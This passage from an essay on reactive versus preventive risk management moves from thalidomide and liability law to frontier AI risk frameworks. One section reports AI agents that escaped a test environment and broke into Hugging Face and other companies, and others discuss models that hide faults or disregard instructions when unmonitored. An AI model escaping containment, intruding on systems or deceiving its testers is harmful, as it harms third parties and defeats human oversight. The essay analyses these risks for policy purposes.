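Britain withdrew thalidomide that month, and most other countries had followed by the end of 1962. Even an immediate worldwide recall would have come too late for many families, because the drug damages the embryo between about 20 and 36 days after fertilisation. The last affected children were therefore born about eight months after their mothers took it.

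The American company Richardson-Merrell applied in 1960 to sell thalidomide in the United States. At the time, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after filing with the FDA unless the agency objected. Clarke's *50 Years* recounts that Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, found the safety data incomplete and kept refusing approval despite pressure from the company. Kelsey could act in advance because of a law that Congress had passed in reaction to an earlier drug.

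But the law let companies give doctors unapproved drugs to try on their patients. Richardson-Merrell distributed more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 people. At least 207 of these patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported having babies with malformations.

Senator Estes Kefauver's bill to tighten drug regulation was losing momentum until he alerted the press to thalidomide in July 1962. Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on October 10, according to the FDA. Manufacturers now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and get the agency's approval before selling it. They also had to record and report adverse effects, which made the next disaster easier to detect. The FDA says the law also ordered a review of the effectiveness of drugs already on sale that had been approved since 1938.

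The requirement to prove effectiveness had little to do with the thalidomide disaster, since the drug was an effective sedative. Kefauver's bill passed because it was ready when the public became angry. A remedy adopted after a disaster may therefore be only partly related to it.

### Liability or regulation?

A government can rely on victims to sue after an accident, or it can set safety rules that apply whether or not an accident has happened. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell gives four factors for choosing between them.

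Shavell compares liability with regulation on four factors. The first is knowledge. If a company understands its product's dangers and possible safeguards better than a regulator would, liability has the advantage because it leaves the choice of safeguards to the company. The second is the ability to pay. A company can't lose more than it owns, so the prospect of a judgment larger than its assets doesn't make it more careful. The third is the chance that the company will never be sued, which is high when the harm is spread thinly over many people, takes years to appear, or can't be traced to one company. The fourth is administrative cost. Regulators have to supervise every company, while courts deal only with cases in which someone has been hurt.

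Inability to pay and escape from lawsuits weaken deterrence together. Suppose a product has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If the maker owns $2 billion and victims have an even chance of suing successfully, it expects to pay

1% × 50% × $2 billion = $10 million a year.

A safeguard that removed the danger for $30 million a year would be a bargain for the public, but the maker would lose money by installing it.

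In *Restraining ChatGPT* (2023), the legal scholar Roee Sarel applied the four factors to OpenAI's chatbot and found that all but one, the chance of escaping a lawsuit, tended to favour liability. The case for liability looks weaker for the most capable AI systems of 2026.

Sarel argued that developers know more than regulators about their own fast-changing technology, which is still true. But Ramakrishnan points out that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating the dangers of their models and publishing what they find. One remedy Ramakrishnan suggests is to make a developer pay extra if it failed to look for or disclose the harm it had caused.

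Whether a developer can pay depends on the size of the harm. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It could compensate many individual victims, but no developer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. Ramakrishnan adds that a company facing a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

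Developers can also escape being sued in several ways. Misinformation from a chatbot may do a little harm to each of many people, so no one has much reason to sue, and by the time someone does, the model may have changed. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that when one company trains a model, another adapts it and a third deploys it, each knows about only some of the risks, and it is hard to say whose fault a failure was. Ramakrishnan would make it easier for victims to sue by letting them take a case to a jury without further proof that the developer had been careless, if the model did something that would be a crime or a serious wrong for a person.

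Sarel expected regulation to be expensive because AI crosses borders and a developer could move its servers to a more lenient country. This is less of a problem for regulating frontier AI, which only a handful of companies build, than for regulating every chatbot.

Liability is well suited to a false legal citation that makes one client lose a case. It does much less to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt the developer, or small injuries to millions of people. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, finds that neither liability nor regulation is better in general and that using both usually works best. Sarel warns that the combination can backfire if obeying the rules protects a company from lawsuits, since the company will then do only the minimum the rules require.

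### The case for trial and error

Wildavsky thought people had become safe largely by waiting for harm to appear and then responding to it. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he criticised "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything until they know it will do no harm. Nobody can know that in advance, so the demand would rule out almost everything. It would also preserve old dangers, because people reduce those by trying new things. In an earlier book, Wildavsky and the anthropologist Mary Douglas called relative safety a "dynamic product of learning from error over time". They warned that suppressing a risk in one place often moves it to another, where people have less experience of dealing with it.

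The policy analyst Adam Thierer credits *Searching for Safety* with inspiring his book *Permissionless Innovation*, first published in 2014. The phrase means that people should normally be free to try new technologies without asking for approval, and that society should deal with problems as they arise. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies a similar view to AI. Dickinson argues that legislators can't gather enough information about a technology that is still changing, and that their early rules may lock in early designs or favour the large companies that help to write them. Dickinson also argues that old, general laws against fraud and negligence already cover most of the harm. Andrews, who would like people to anticipate more, accepts that reactive tools waste less effort on dangers that turn out to be insignificant, because they rest on evidence.

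The history of thalidomide supports this argument in some ways. Laboratories traditionally screened drugs on mice, which are less sensitive to thalidomide than rabbits or monkeys, and they did not learn how much species can differ in their reactions to a drug until the disaster. A forecaster in 1961 probably would not have predicted that thalidomide would become a useful medicine again, either. That discovery began in 1965, when a physician gave it to leprosy patients as a sedative, and doctors now also use it against multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells. Caution probably kept some useful drugs off the market, along with useless ones. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the 1962 law and 15.7 a year in the decade after it.

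The elixir supports Wildavsky's argument much less well, because the danger had already been published and anyone could have confirmed it with a few laboratory animals. Those animal tests would also have been a form of trial and error, but with far less harm from an error. Wildavsky shows that people need experience to become safe, but not that they have to get it from their customers, who in this case included children with sore throats. His argument is strongest when a danger would appear only in ordinary use, after every reasonable test.

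### When reaction works

Each step of the response can fail, and the ways in which it fails give the conditions under which reacting is a reasonable plan.

Responding after harm appears works only if the harm is bounded, because people can only learn from an accident that leaves them able to apply the lesson. They therefore can't rely on reacting to irreversible catastrophes. For smaller harms, the extent of the damage depends on how many people are exposed before the first results come in. Massengill had made only 240 gallons of Elixir Sulfanilamide, whereas thalidomide was on sale in dozens of countries before anyone understood the harm it caused. A company that releases the same AI model to hundreds of millions of people in a day is running one very large trial, and trial and error works best with many small ones.

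Harm also has to be visible before people can respond to it. The elixir killed people within about three weeks, with unmistakable signs of kidney failure. Thalidomide caused a striking and otherwise very rare combination of birth defects. If it had instead made heart disease slightly more common at age sixty, doctors might still be prescribing it for morning sickness. Even though the injuries were so conspicuous, nobody knows how many pregnancies the drug ended.

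Someone then has to be able to trace the harm to its cause. The American Medical Association could do this quickly for the elixir because every victim had taken the same product and a laboratory could analyse it. Lenz had more difficulty because some mothers had forgotten taking a sleeping pill or hadn't thought it worth mentioning.

Finally, the harm has to be slow enough for people to correct it. About five weeks passed between the first shipments of elixir and the first report of deaths, and the search for the bottles began soon afterwards. With thalidomide the delay was about four years. There were more than 10,000 affected births between 1957 and 1962, an average of more than five a day. Lenz and McBride would have spared at least 150 children for each month they had been quicker, and probably more towards the end, when more women were taking the drug.

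### The AI agent incidents of 2026

AI agents are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The table gives the dates, mostly from KTVU.

| Incident | Occurred | Detected | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into several computer clusters at Hugging Face | July 9–13 | By July 13 (Hugging Face); July 20 (OpenAI) | July 16 (Hugging Face); July 21 (OpenAI) |
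| Anthropic's Claude enters three organisations | Before July 30 | In a review of 141,000 test runs | July 30 |
| Meta's Muse enters another company | Before August 5 | By August 5 | August 5 |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies | May | By September 18 | September 18 |

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is the best documented case. It began when OpenAI's models got out of a test environment. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they entered Hugging Face's systems on July 11. Hugging Face detected the attack with monitoring software that uses AI to separate real warnings from daily noise, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It cut off the models' access on July 13.

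Hugging Face could tell that its attackers were AI agents, but it took another week to establish whose they were. Willison reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16 to ask about the effects of the attack, unaware that its own agents had carried it out. On July 20, while investigating what it thought was a separate problem, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

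The damage in these cases seems to have been limited, since the agents entered at most three organisations in each incident. But the reactive process was not always the reason. Anthropic, for example, began its search only after the agents had finished.

These incidents could easily have gone unnoticed or unreported. Hugging Face noticed its intruders because it had unusually good monitoring. Anthropic found its three cases by searching its own records. Google disclosed the May intrusions about four months later, and only after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Laws requiring developers to report incidents can shorten such delays, but only for incidents the developer has noticed. Anthropic's search also produced evidence that victims could use against the company, which is the disincentive Ramakrishnan describes.

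Investigators cannot always tell whose AI system was responsible. In September the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Their tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce said it could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. When the developer is unknown, people who are harmed cannot tell whom to sue or which model should be recalled.

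The attack's speed was the greatest difficulty in responding to it. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The attack lasted four and a half days, so they averaged roughly 160 actions an hour. Hugging Face stopped the agents within days but needed to use AI itself to reconstruct what had happened. The company responsible for the agents did not identify them until a week after the attack ended.

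The investigation that followed was detailed but limited. OpenAI published a 37-page report on August 26, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI itself traced the agents' behaviour back to May, so the outside analysis left out about the first two months and could have missed earlier causes.

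If OpenAI had recognised the danger when the behaviour first appeared, it would have had more than two months to correct it before its agents reached Hugging Face.

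## Finding and reducing risks before harm

To correct a danger before anyone gets hurt, a company has to look for it. Engineers in older industries do this routinely. They identify the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compare the risk with a limit. If the risk is too high, they add safeguards and estimate it again. Once people are using the product, the engineers monitor it and repeat the process, because use reveals hazards that nobody listed and safeguards that work less well than expected.

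*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows international standards in adding a planning stage at the start. There, the company sets out what the product is for, how people might misuse it, and how much risk the company will accept. Fixing the limit on risk early makes sense because managers who have spent a year on a product will be tempted to choose a limit it already meets.

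### An agent that pays the bills

Suppose a company with 40 employees gives an AI agent access to its email and bank account so that the agent can pay invoices. About 12 forged invoices arrive each year, for $8,000 on average. In a trial before launch, the agent pays 25 out of 100 fake invoices. The expected loss is therefore

12 forgeries × 25% × $8,000 = $24,000 a year.

The company's limit is $2,000, so it adds a rule that the agent may pay only into bank accounts an employee has approved. In a second trial, one fake invoice in 100 gets through, which brings the expected loss down to $960. This is under the limit, but one failure in 100 trials is too little evidence to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could easily be 5%, which would make the expected loss $4,800. The company should run several hundred more trials before it relies on the rule.

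Six months after launch, a manager discovers that the clerk who approves new accounts gets 30 requests a week and has stopped phoning suppliers to check them. The safeguard has weakened, although nobody has changed the software. A company that assessed the risks only once would have missed this.

The company also has to decide what kind of safeguard to use. Safety standards rank design changes first, then guards, then warnings and instructions. The safest design here is an agent that can prepare payments but cannot send them. The approved-account rule is a guard, and a memo telling staff to watch for forgeries is an instruction. Ziosi and colleagues explain that protection built into the design is likely to last, whereas guards can fail and people may ignore instructions.

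### Bow ties, failure modes and scenarios

The managers thought of forged invoices because everyone has heard of them. To find less obvious dangers, they need a method. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews ten techniques from other industries that AI companies could borrow, and recommends bow-tie analysis partly because it is simple.

A bow tie diagram starts with one unwanted event in the middle of the page, such as "the agent sends money to the wrong account". On the left, the analysts draw lines from the possible causes: a forged invoice, an email with hidden instructions for the agent, or a misread account number. On the right, they draw lines to the possible consequences. The company loses the money, the real supplier goes unpaid and stops delivering, or there isn't enough left for wages. Then they mark the safeguards on each line. The approved-account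 rule goes on the left, and a daily payment limit of $20,000 goes on the right because it protects the wages but can't prevent a wrong payment. The line to the unpaid supplier has no safeguard, which the managers might not have noticed without the drawing. The diagram covers only the event chosen for the middle.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts start with the parts of a system and write down how each could fail and what would happen as a result. Many then score each failure from 1 to 10 on severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores to decide what to work on first.

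| Part | Failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-account list | Contains an account nobody checked | Agent pays a thief | 7 | 4 | 8 | 224 |
| Email reader | Obeys hidden instructions | Thief empties the account | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |
| Payment scheduler | Pays an invoice twice | Company is short of cash until the refund | 3 | 8 | 6 | 144 |
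| Invoice reader | Misplaces a decimal point | Company overpays a supplier | 6 | 3 | 2 | 36 |

The emptied account and the duplicate payment both score 144, although the first could ruin the company and the second is a nuisance. Analysts therefore usually look at the most severe failures separately, whatever their score. FMEA can also miss accidents in which every part works as intended. For example, if the email reader correctly marks invoices as urgent and the scheduler correctly pays urgent invoices before the clerk's daily check, a forger could get a fake invoice paid before the clerk checks it by writing "urgent" on it. Engineers developed FMEA for machinery, and Koessler and Schuett left it out of their ten techniques because they excluded those designed for hardware reliability. Other researchers have adapted it for AI.

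In scenario analysis, the managers imagine how the future might unfold and look for the risks in each version. In one version, 3,000 companies use the same agent two years from now. A criminal buys a copy, tries forged invoices on it until one gets through, and sends that invoice to all 3,000 companies on the same morning. The bank's fraud team can freeze a few bad payments a day but not thousands. Neither the bow tie nor the FMEA table included this danger, because both covered only one company.

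The managers can then ask experts how likely the scenario is. In the Delphi technique, the experts give their estimates separately and often anonymously, read one another's reasons, and estimate again. Suppose five fraud specialists put the chance at 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 60%. The specialist who said 60% explains that criminals have already done this to a similar product, which the others didn't know, and in the next round the estimates run from 30% to 60%. In a meeting, that specialist might have deferred to the majority. The technique can't correct for something all five have overlooked.

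### How frontier AI developers look for danger

Developers of the most capable models rely mainly on capability evaluations, which are tests of whether a model can do something dangerous. To evaluate hacking, testers might choose a kind of attack that would do serious harm, divide it into tasks, and build a practice network for the model to attack. They give the model good tools and many attempts, because a criminal would do the same. Then they compare its score with a threshold the developer has set. Koessler and Schuett describe an early example. Before releasing GPT-4 and Claude in 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic let the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, test whether the models could copy themselves and acquire resources on their own.

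In red-teaming, testers act as attackers. The term comes from computer security, where a red team tries to break into its own organisation. AI companies also use it for attempts to make a model produce harmful output despite its safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition in which entrants made more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven developers. They also warn that results depend on the red team's skill, and that red teams regularly miss failures that appear after release. Developers can therefore learn much more from a red team's success than from its failure.

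Developers use the thresholds in different ways. Under its 2025 framework, Meta would withhold a model that crossed a threshold or stop developing it. Anthropic and OpenAI used theirs to set stricter security and safeguards at each successive level. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for a safety margin, because testers may underestimate a model's capabilities and users may later find ways to increase them. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often left this margin out.

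### What other industries do that AI developers don't

Even if the tests predict real-world behaviour well, a capability is only part of a risk. The danger from a model that can hack hospitals also depends on how many criminals want to use it and how well hospitals defend themselves. A capability threshold therefore doesn't specify how often people will come to harm. American aviation rules, by contrast, allow a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. At that rate, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year could expect one about every twenty years.

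Many AI developers report marginal risk, which is the increase in risk over some baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. This can hide a large cumulative increase. If each of ten successive releases is 10% more dangerous than the one before, the risk grows to about 2.6 times its original level, though the developer reports only a small increase each time. Ziosi and colleagues also found that developers' frameworks usually consider risks one at a time and don't state how to add them up. Eight independent disasters, each with a 1% chance of happening, add up to a nearly 8% chance of at least one, so a developer could accept each risk but not the total.

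Outside checks are weaker too. In many supposedly external AI audits, the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the audit's scope, and could sometimes veto publication of bad results. Developers also tend to use their most advanced models internally first, and outsiders know little about how they decide that this is safe. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) suggests some simple remedies that don't need a breakthrough in AI research. Financial institutions make one person responsible for each kind of risk, and those people meet regularly as a committee. Large firms commonly have an internal audit team as well as an external one.

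Better science alone would leave many of the gaps in AI risk management open. Ziosi and colleagues list 39 open problems and attribute only eight to a lack of scientific or technical consensus. Another 12 are failures to put into practice what people already agree on. In the remaining 19, either AI is hard to fit into established risk management or its developers' methods conflict with it.

### Making the developer prove safety

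*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the burden of proof on developers. A regulator would choose categories of risk and set a limit for each, and a developer would have to show that its activities kept each risk below its limit. A developer therefore couldn't deploy a model if nobody knew how dangerous it was, whereas gaps in the evidence benefit the developer when nothing has to be proved before a release.

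As illustrations, they suggest limits of 1 in 100,000 for a catastrophe involving AI-enabled biological weapons or a widespread loss of control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. These examples don't specify what period a limit covers, or whether it applies to one model or the whole industry. A regulator would have to settle both, because a limit of 1 in 1,000 for each model would allow roughly a 10% chance of disaster over 100 models.

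It is also very hard to prove that a probability is so small. A developer would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance of failure is below 1 in 100,000. Nobody can run that many trials of a loss of control, so the developer would need to explain why the system is safe. Wasil and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence that could help. The simplest is evidence about what a model does. In a "sandwiching" experiment, for example, a novice gives feedback to an AI system while it learns a task, and then an expert checks whether it has learned the task or just how to please the novice.

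Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model can recognise that it is being tested. Wasil and colleagues therefore also want evidence from the model's internal workings. They propose giving the developer 100 models that behave identically in the test, an unknown number of which would disregard instructions when unmonitored. The developer would have to identify the deceptive models by examining their internal workings. In 2024 they knew of no research on the detailed workings of models that could meaningfully strengthen an argument for safety. They also accept evidence about how the developer trained the model and runs its organisation, including its information security and emergency plans.

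Developers could present all this in a safety case, as British nuclear operators have done since 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted safety cases for some risks, but specialists in older industries think that AI researchers have misunderstood the method. Feakins and colleagues object to judging a model only at its release. They say that engineers normally revise a safety case from the start of development until the product goes out of service. One published AI example offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision already made.

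The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar complaint. He thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning and that they would do better to collect evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that writing a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This is a good answer to Greenblatt, but it doesn't address another doubt that Ziosi and colleagues raise. Engineers designed safety cases for mature technologies, and the method is less useful when risks are numerous, vague or hard to model. Even a developer that starts its safety case at the beginning of development can't include hazards that nobody has thought of.

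### If-then commitments

A developer can promise less than proof of safety. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". Karnofsky (2024) adds that the developer will delay deployment if necessary. As in the proactive stance, the developer looks for the danger and chooses the remedy in advance. But the commitment also resembles a reaction, because the developer takes on most of the burden only if the warning sign appears.

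A developer's promise to restrict access to a model is closer to the reactive stance if the trigger is actual harm rather than a test result. Suppose the danger is that a model could help criminals break into hospital computers. One developer promises to restrict access if its model plays a part in a real attack on a hospital. Another promises to do so if its model breaks into three out of ten practice networks in a test run before release.

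The advantages of the trigger based on real harm are that a real attack is hard to dispute and that the developer won't lose customers over a danger that exists only in a laboratory. But patients have to suffer first, and then someone has to trace the attack to the model, which took OpenAI a week after the Hugging Face attack. The trigger is also useless against an irreversible catastrophe. A developer that uses it is planning to react, although it will react faster if it has already built the safeguard.

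A test can set off the response without a victim. It may also raise a false alarm, or miss a real danger because the testers chose the wrong tasks. And since safeguards take time to build, the trigger has to come early enough:

margin below the dangerous level = improvement per month × months needed to build the safeguard.

If models gain five percentage points a month on the hacking test and the safeguard takes four months to build, the threshold should be at least 20 points below the dangerous score. A developer that sets it at the dangerous score will have to stop for four months or break its promise, just when its new model is most valuable. Because scores can jump from one model to the next, the margin probably needs to be more than 20 points.

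Critics doubt that developers will stop in time. In *Science*, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended commitments that take effect when a model shows a "red-line" capability. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* responds that this means racing to the brink and hoping they can stop there. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a promise written in 2020 to pause development if AI showed what looked like deceptive behaviour or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done these things, or come close, and the essay concludes that companies should now pause. Someone who wrote that promise might reasonably have wanted to revise it after seeing how little harm the first deceptive models could do. Still, the example shows how easily people can get used to a warning sign before they act on it.

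### Karnofsky's case for imperfect promises

Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that developers should make such commitments before anyone knows how to write good ones. He starts by pointing out how little anyone can know about the dangers of models that don't exist yet. To assess the risk that AI will help someone make a biological weapon, a developer would like to know which steps AI makes easier, for whom and by how much. There may be no solid answers until a model can already give such help, and by then the danger may be serious. Other industries took decades to develop mature risk management.

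Some people therefore want to delay AI until risk management matures, and others want to delay regulation until then. Karnofsky finds both options unattractive because the wait could be so long. He suggests that companies develop risk management the way they develop software, by releasing a rough version, finding its flaws, and improving it. Google DeepMind called its first framework, published in 2024, "exploratory". One of its thresholds, for models that could fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on poorly defended organisations, left a lot of room for interpretation. OpenAI marked its framework as a beta version. Karnofsky would rather critics ask how often companies revise these documents, and whether they resolve the open questions, than complain that the first versions lack rigour.

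He accepts that governments can't revise laws so easily, since every change means another political fight. Governments could instead require companies to publish their practices and submit to outside audits, while letting the companies work out the details, or create expert institutes with limited powers that legislators could extend later.

Karnofsky is right that a company can learn things from a rough threshold that it would not learn without one. But customers usually tell a software company when its first version is bad, whereas a company with a weak safety threshold may get no feedback until there is an accident, so it needs tests and outside critics. A company that can revise its threshold can also loosen it, and will be most tempted to do so when a valuable model has just crossed it. The company could guard against this by applying any looser threshold only to models it has not yet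 tested. According to Karnofsky, companies had made few public revisions of any kind by December 2024. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI, companies that would prefer flexible promises to strict rules.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Searching for hazards protects people only once someone fixes what the search finds. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models to find security flaws in important software before attackers do. Anthropic also uses its models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes the results of that search, and these were the totals on November 2.

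| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by AI | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without an outside check. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Even at 100 patches a month, faster than their pace so far, they would need almost four years to patch the rest, and Anthropic keeps finding more.

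The security company VulnCheck came to a harsher conclusion from the public ledger where Anthropic lists flaws it has reported or plans to report. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) says VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that between September 8 and November 2 the number of possible flaws rose by 11,813 while the number marked fixed rose by 15.

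The figures of 217 and 629 are compatible because they count different things. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 flaws have the status "fixed" in the ledger, while maintainers have released patches for 629 reported flaws, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and used its article to advertise its products. But most of the reported flaws remain unpatched on either count.

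Some of the reported flaws may not need a patch. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that many reports duplicated the company's other findings, and that the company no longer counts them. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports and found that 19 did not describe security flaws and six described minor ones. Attackers have also made little use of the flaws so far. VulnCheck found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws, and knew of attacks using only two.

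Software companies with paid engineers have done better with their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. The open-source figures show what happens when flaws are found much faster but the number of people fixing them stays about the same, though they can't show how well the whole project is working because they leave out these companies' results.

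Part of the difficulty is that people have to check what the AI finds. Anthropic says that human review limits how many flaws it can report, and in October it launched a service that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. This removes Anthropic's bottleneck by giving the work to maintainers, who were already overloaded. Some had earlier asked the company to slow down because a serious flaw takes about two weeks to patch. KIberblick runs a much smaller search and checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is small and self-reported, but it suggests that Anthropic might get more flaws repaired by sending fewer, better reports and paying for some of the repairs.

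A patch protects only those who install it. Once maintainers release one, attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and use it against anyone who hasn't updated.

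## When a response comes too late

Waiting for harm to appear before acting can fail for any of three reasons. Some harms are irreversible, some spread faster than institutions can respond, and some technologies become so entrenched that nobody can change them once their dangers are clear. These are reasons to act early, but each applies only to certain risks, so they don't justify restricting new technology in general.

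### Irreversible harm

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom classifies risks by how many people they threaten and whether those people could recover. Victims of an endurable disaster can repair the damage or find ways to live with it, while a terminal disaster kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. An existential risk threatens all of humanity with a terminal disaster, which would either end intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what that life could achieve.

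Bostrom calls the reactive approach "unworkable" for existential risks, because trial and error works only if someone can learn from the error. People must instead foresee kinds of danger they have never faced and accept the economic costs and moral burdens of preventing them. Markets will probably supply too little prevention, because everyone benefits from a lower risk of extinction, whether or not they help pay for it.

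The argument covers only harms of this kind. Bostrom lists Chernobyl, both world wars and AIDS among the disasters from which people have learned by trial and error. Many smaller harms are irreversible for their victims but not for society. The children injured by thalidomide never recovered, for example, but legislators could still react by changing the drug law. A government may have good reasons to prevent such harms in advance, but it has to weigh the costs and benefits, because it can't argue that reacting is impossible.

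One objection is that people can learn about a catastrophe from smaller accidents of the same type. Bostrom concedes this for meteors, because small impacts help scientists estimate the chance of one that would wipe out a species. AI developers might similarly learn about losing control of a powerful system from the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But Bostrom adds that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. A more capable AI system might also behave quite differently from a weaker one, for example by hiding its faults during tests, whereas large meteors obey the same physics as small ones. Small accidents are therefore useful evidence about AI, but they can't show that a much stronger system would be safe.

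Another objection is that people can imagine almost any technology causing extinction, so the argument could justify stopping everything. For example, some people worried before the first atomic test that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom still uses it as his first example of a man-made existential risk because nobody could rule it out with the knowledge of the time. The best reply is that an irreversible danger is a reason to investigate early, and the result should decide what happens next. Physicists could study the ignition of the atmosphere by calculation, without exploding anything. If they had found a substantial chance of it, they should have cancelled the test, but they found it impossible, so this particular danger was no reason to cancel.

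### Harm that outpaces the response

Suppose a regulator needs 12 months to respond to a harm. If the number of people exposed keeps doubling at a steady rate, it grows during that time by a factor of

2^(response time ÷ doubling time).

If a remedy takes 12 months to arrive, exposure that doubles every 4 months grows eightfold in that time, while exposure that doubles every 24 months grows only 1.4 times. To hold the faster product to the same growth as the slower one, the regulator would have to respond within two months. Responding a month sooner would reduce the final number of people exposed by about 16% in the faster case and 3% in the slower one.

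In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI is advancing faster than legislators can respond. He writes that AI models took only four years to go from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress can take several years to pass a law, and by the time it agrees on rules for one generation of models, companies may be selling another with different dangers.

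The formula exaggerates the future growth of a product that is already popular, because a product with a billion users can double only three times before it has reached everyone on Earth. This limit doesn't help a slow regulator much, since its remedy would then arrive when exposure was at its highest. The better objection is that fast growth isn't harmful in itself. If a chatbot occasionally recommends a bad restaurant, eight times as many bad recommendations will still do less damage than a badly written law.

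Institutions can also respond faster. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) propose if-then rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. Legislators would debate the requirements beforehand, which is usually the slowest part, so a regulator would then only have to establish that a model had reached a milestone.

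Bengio and colleagues add that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early, though they don't calculate the difference. They note that people took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that for AI decades could be too long. Their claim seems right for hiring experts or requiring companies to report incidents, which are cheap even if the danger never arrives, but less obviously right for halting development, which would also delay the benefits.

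### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued that people can easily change a technology when it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it and resist any change. For example, a city could easily have limited cars in the early 1900s, but hardly anyone would have known why it should. When the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit discovered in the 1950s that exhaust fumes were causing the smog in Los Angeles, millions of people already drove to work.

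In *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016), the legal scholar Edward Parson rejects the literal reading of the dilemma, that nobody can ever control a technology well because they will always lack either the knowledge or the power. Industrial countries have reduced a great deal of pollution and made many products safer since Collingridge wrote. Parson explains these successes by considering separately how much people knew about each risk and how much control they had over it.

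The dilemma is less severe when a new technology does harm in a familiar way. As Parson puts it, "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements." An engine may burn fuel in a new way, but chemists can measure its exhaust and already know what the gases do to people's lungs. Regulators often still act late. Carmakers put millions of polluting cars on the road before regulators caught up. Parson warns that this pattern counts as success only if nature is resilient enough to recover in the meantime.

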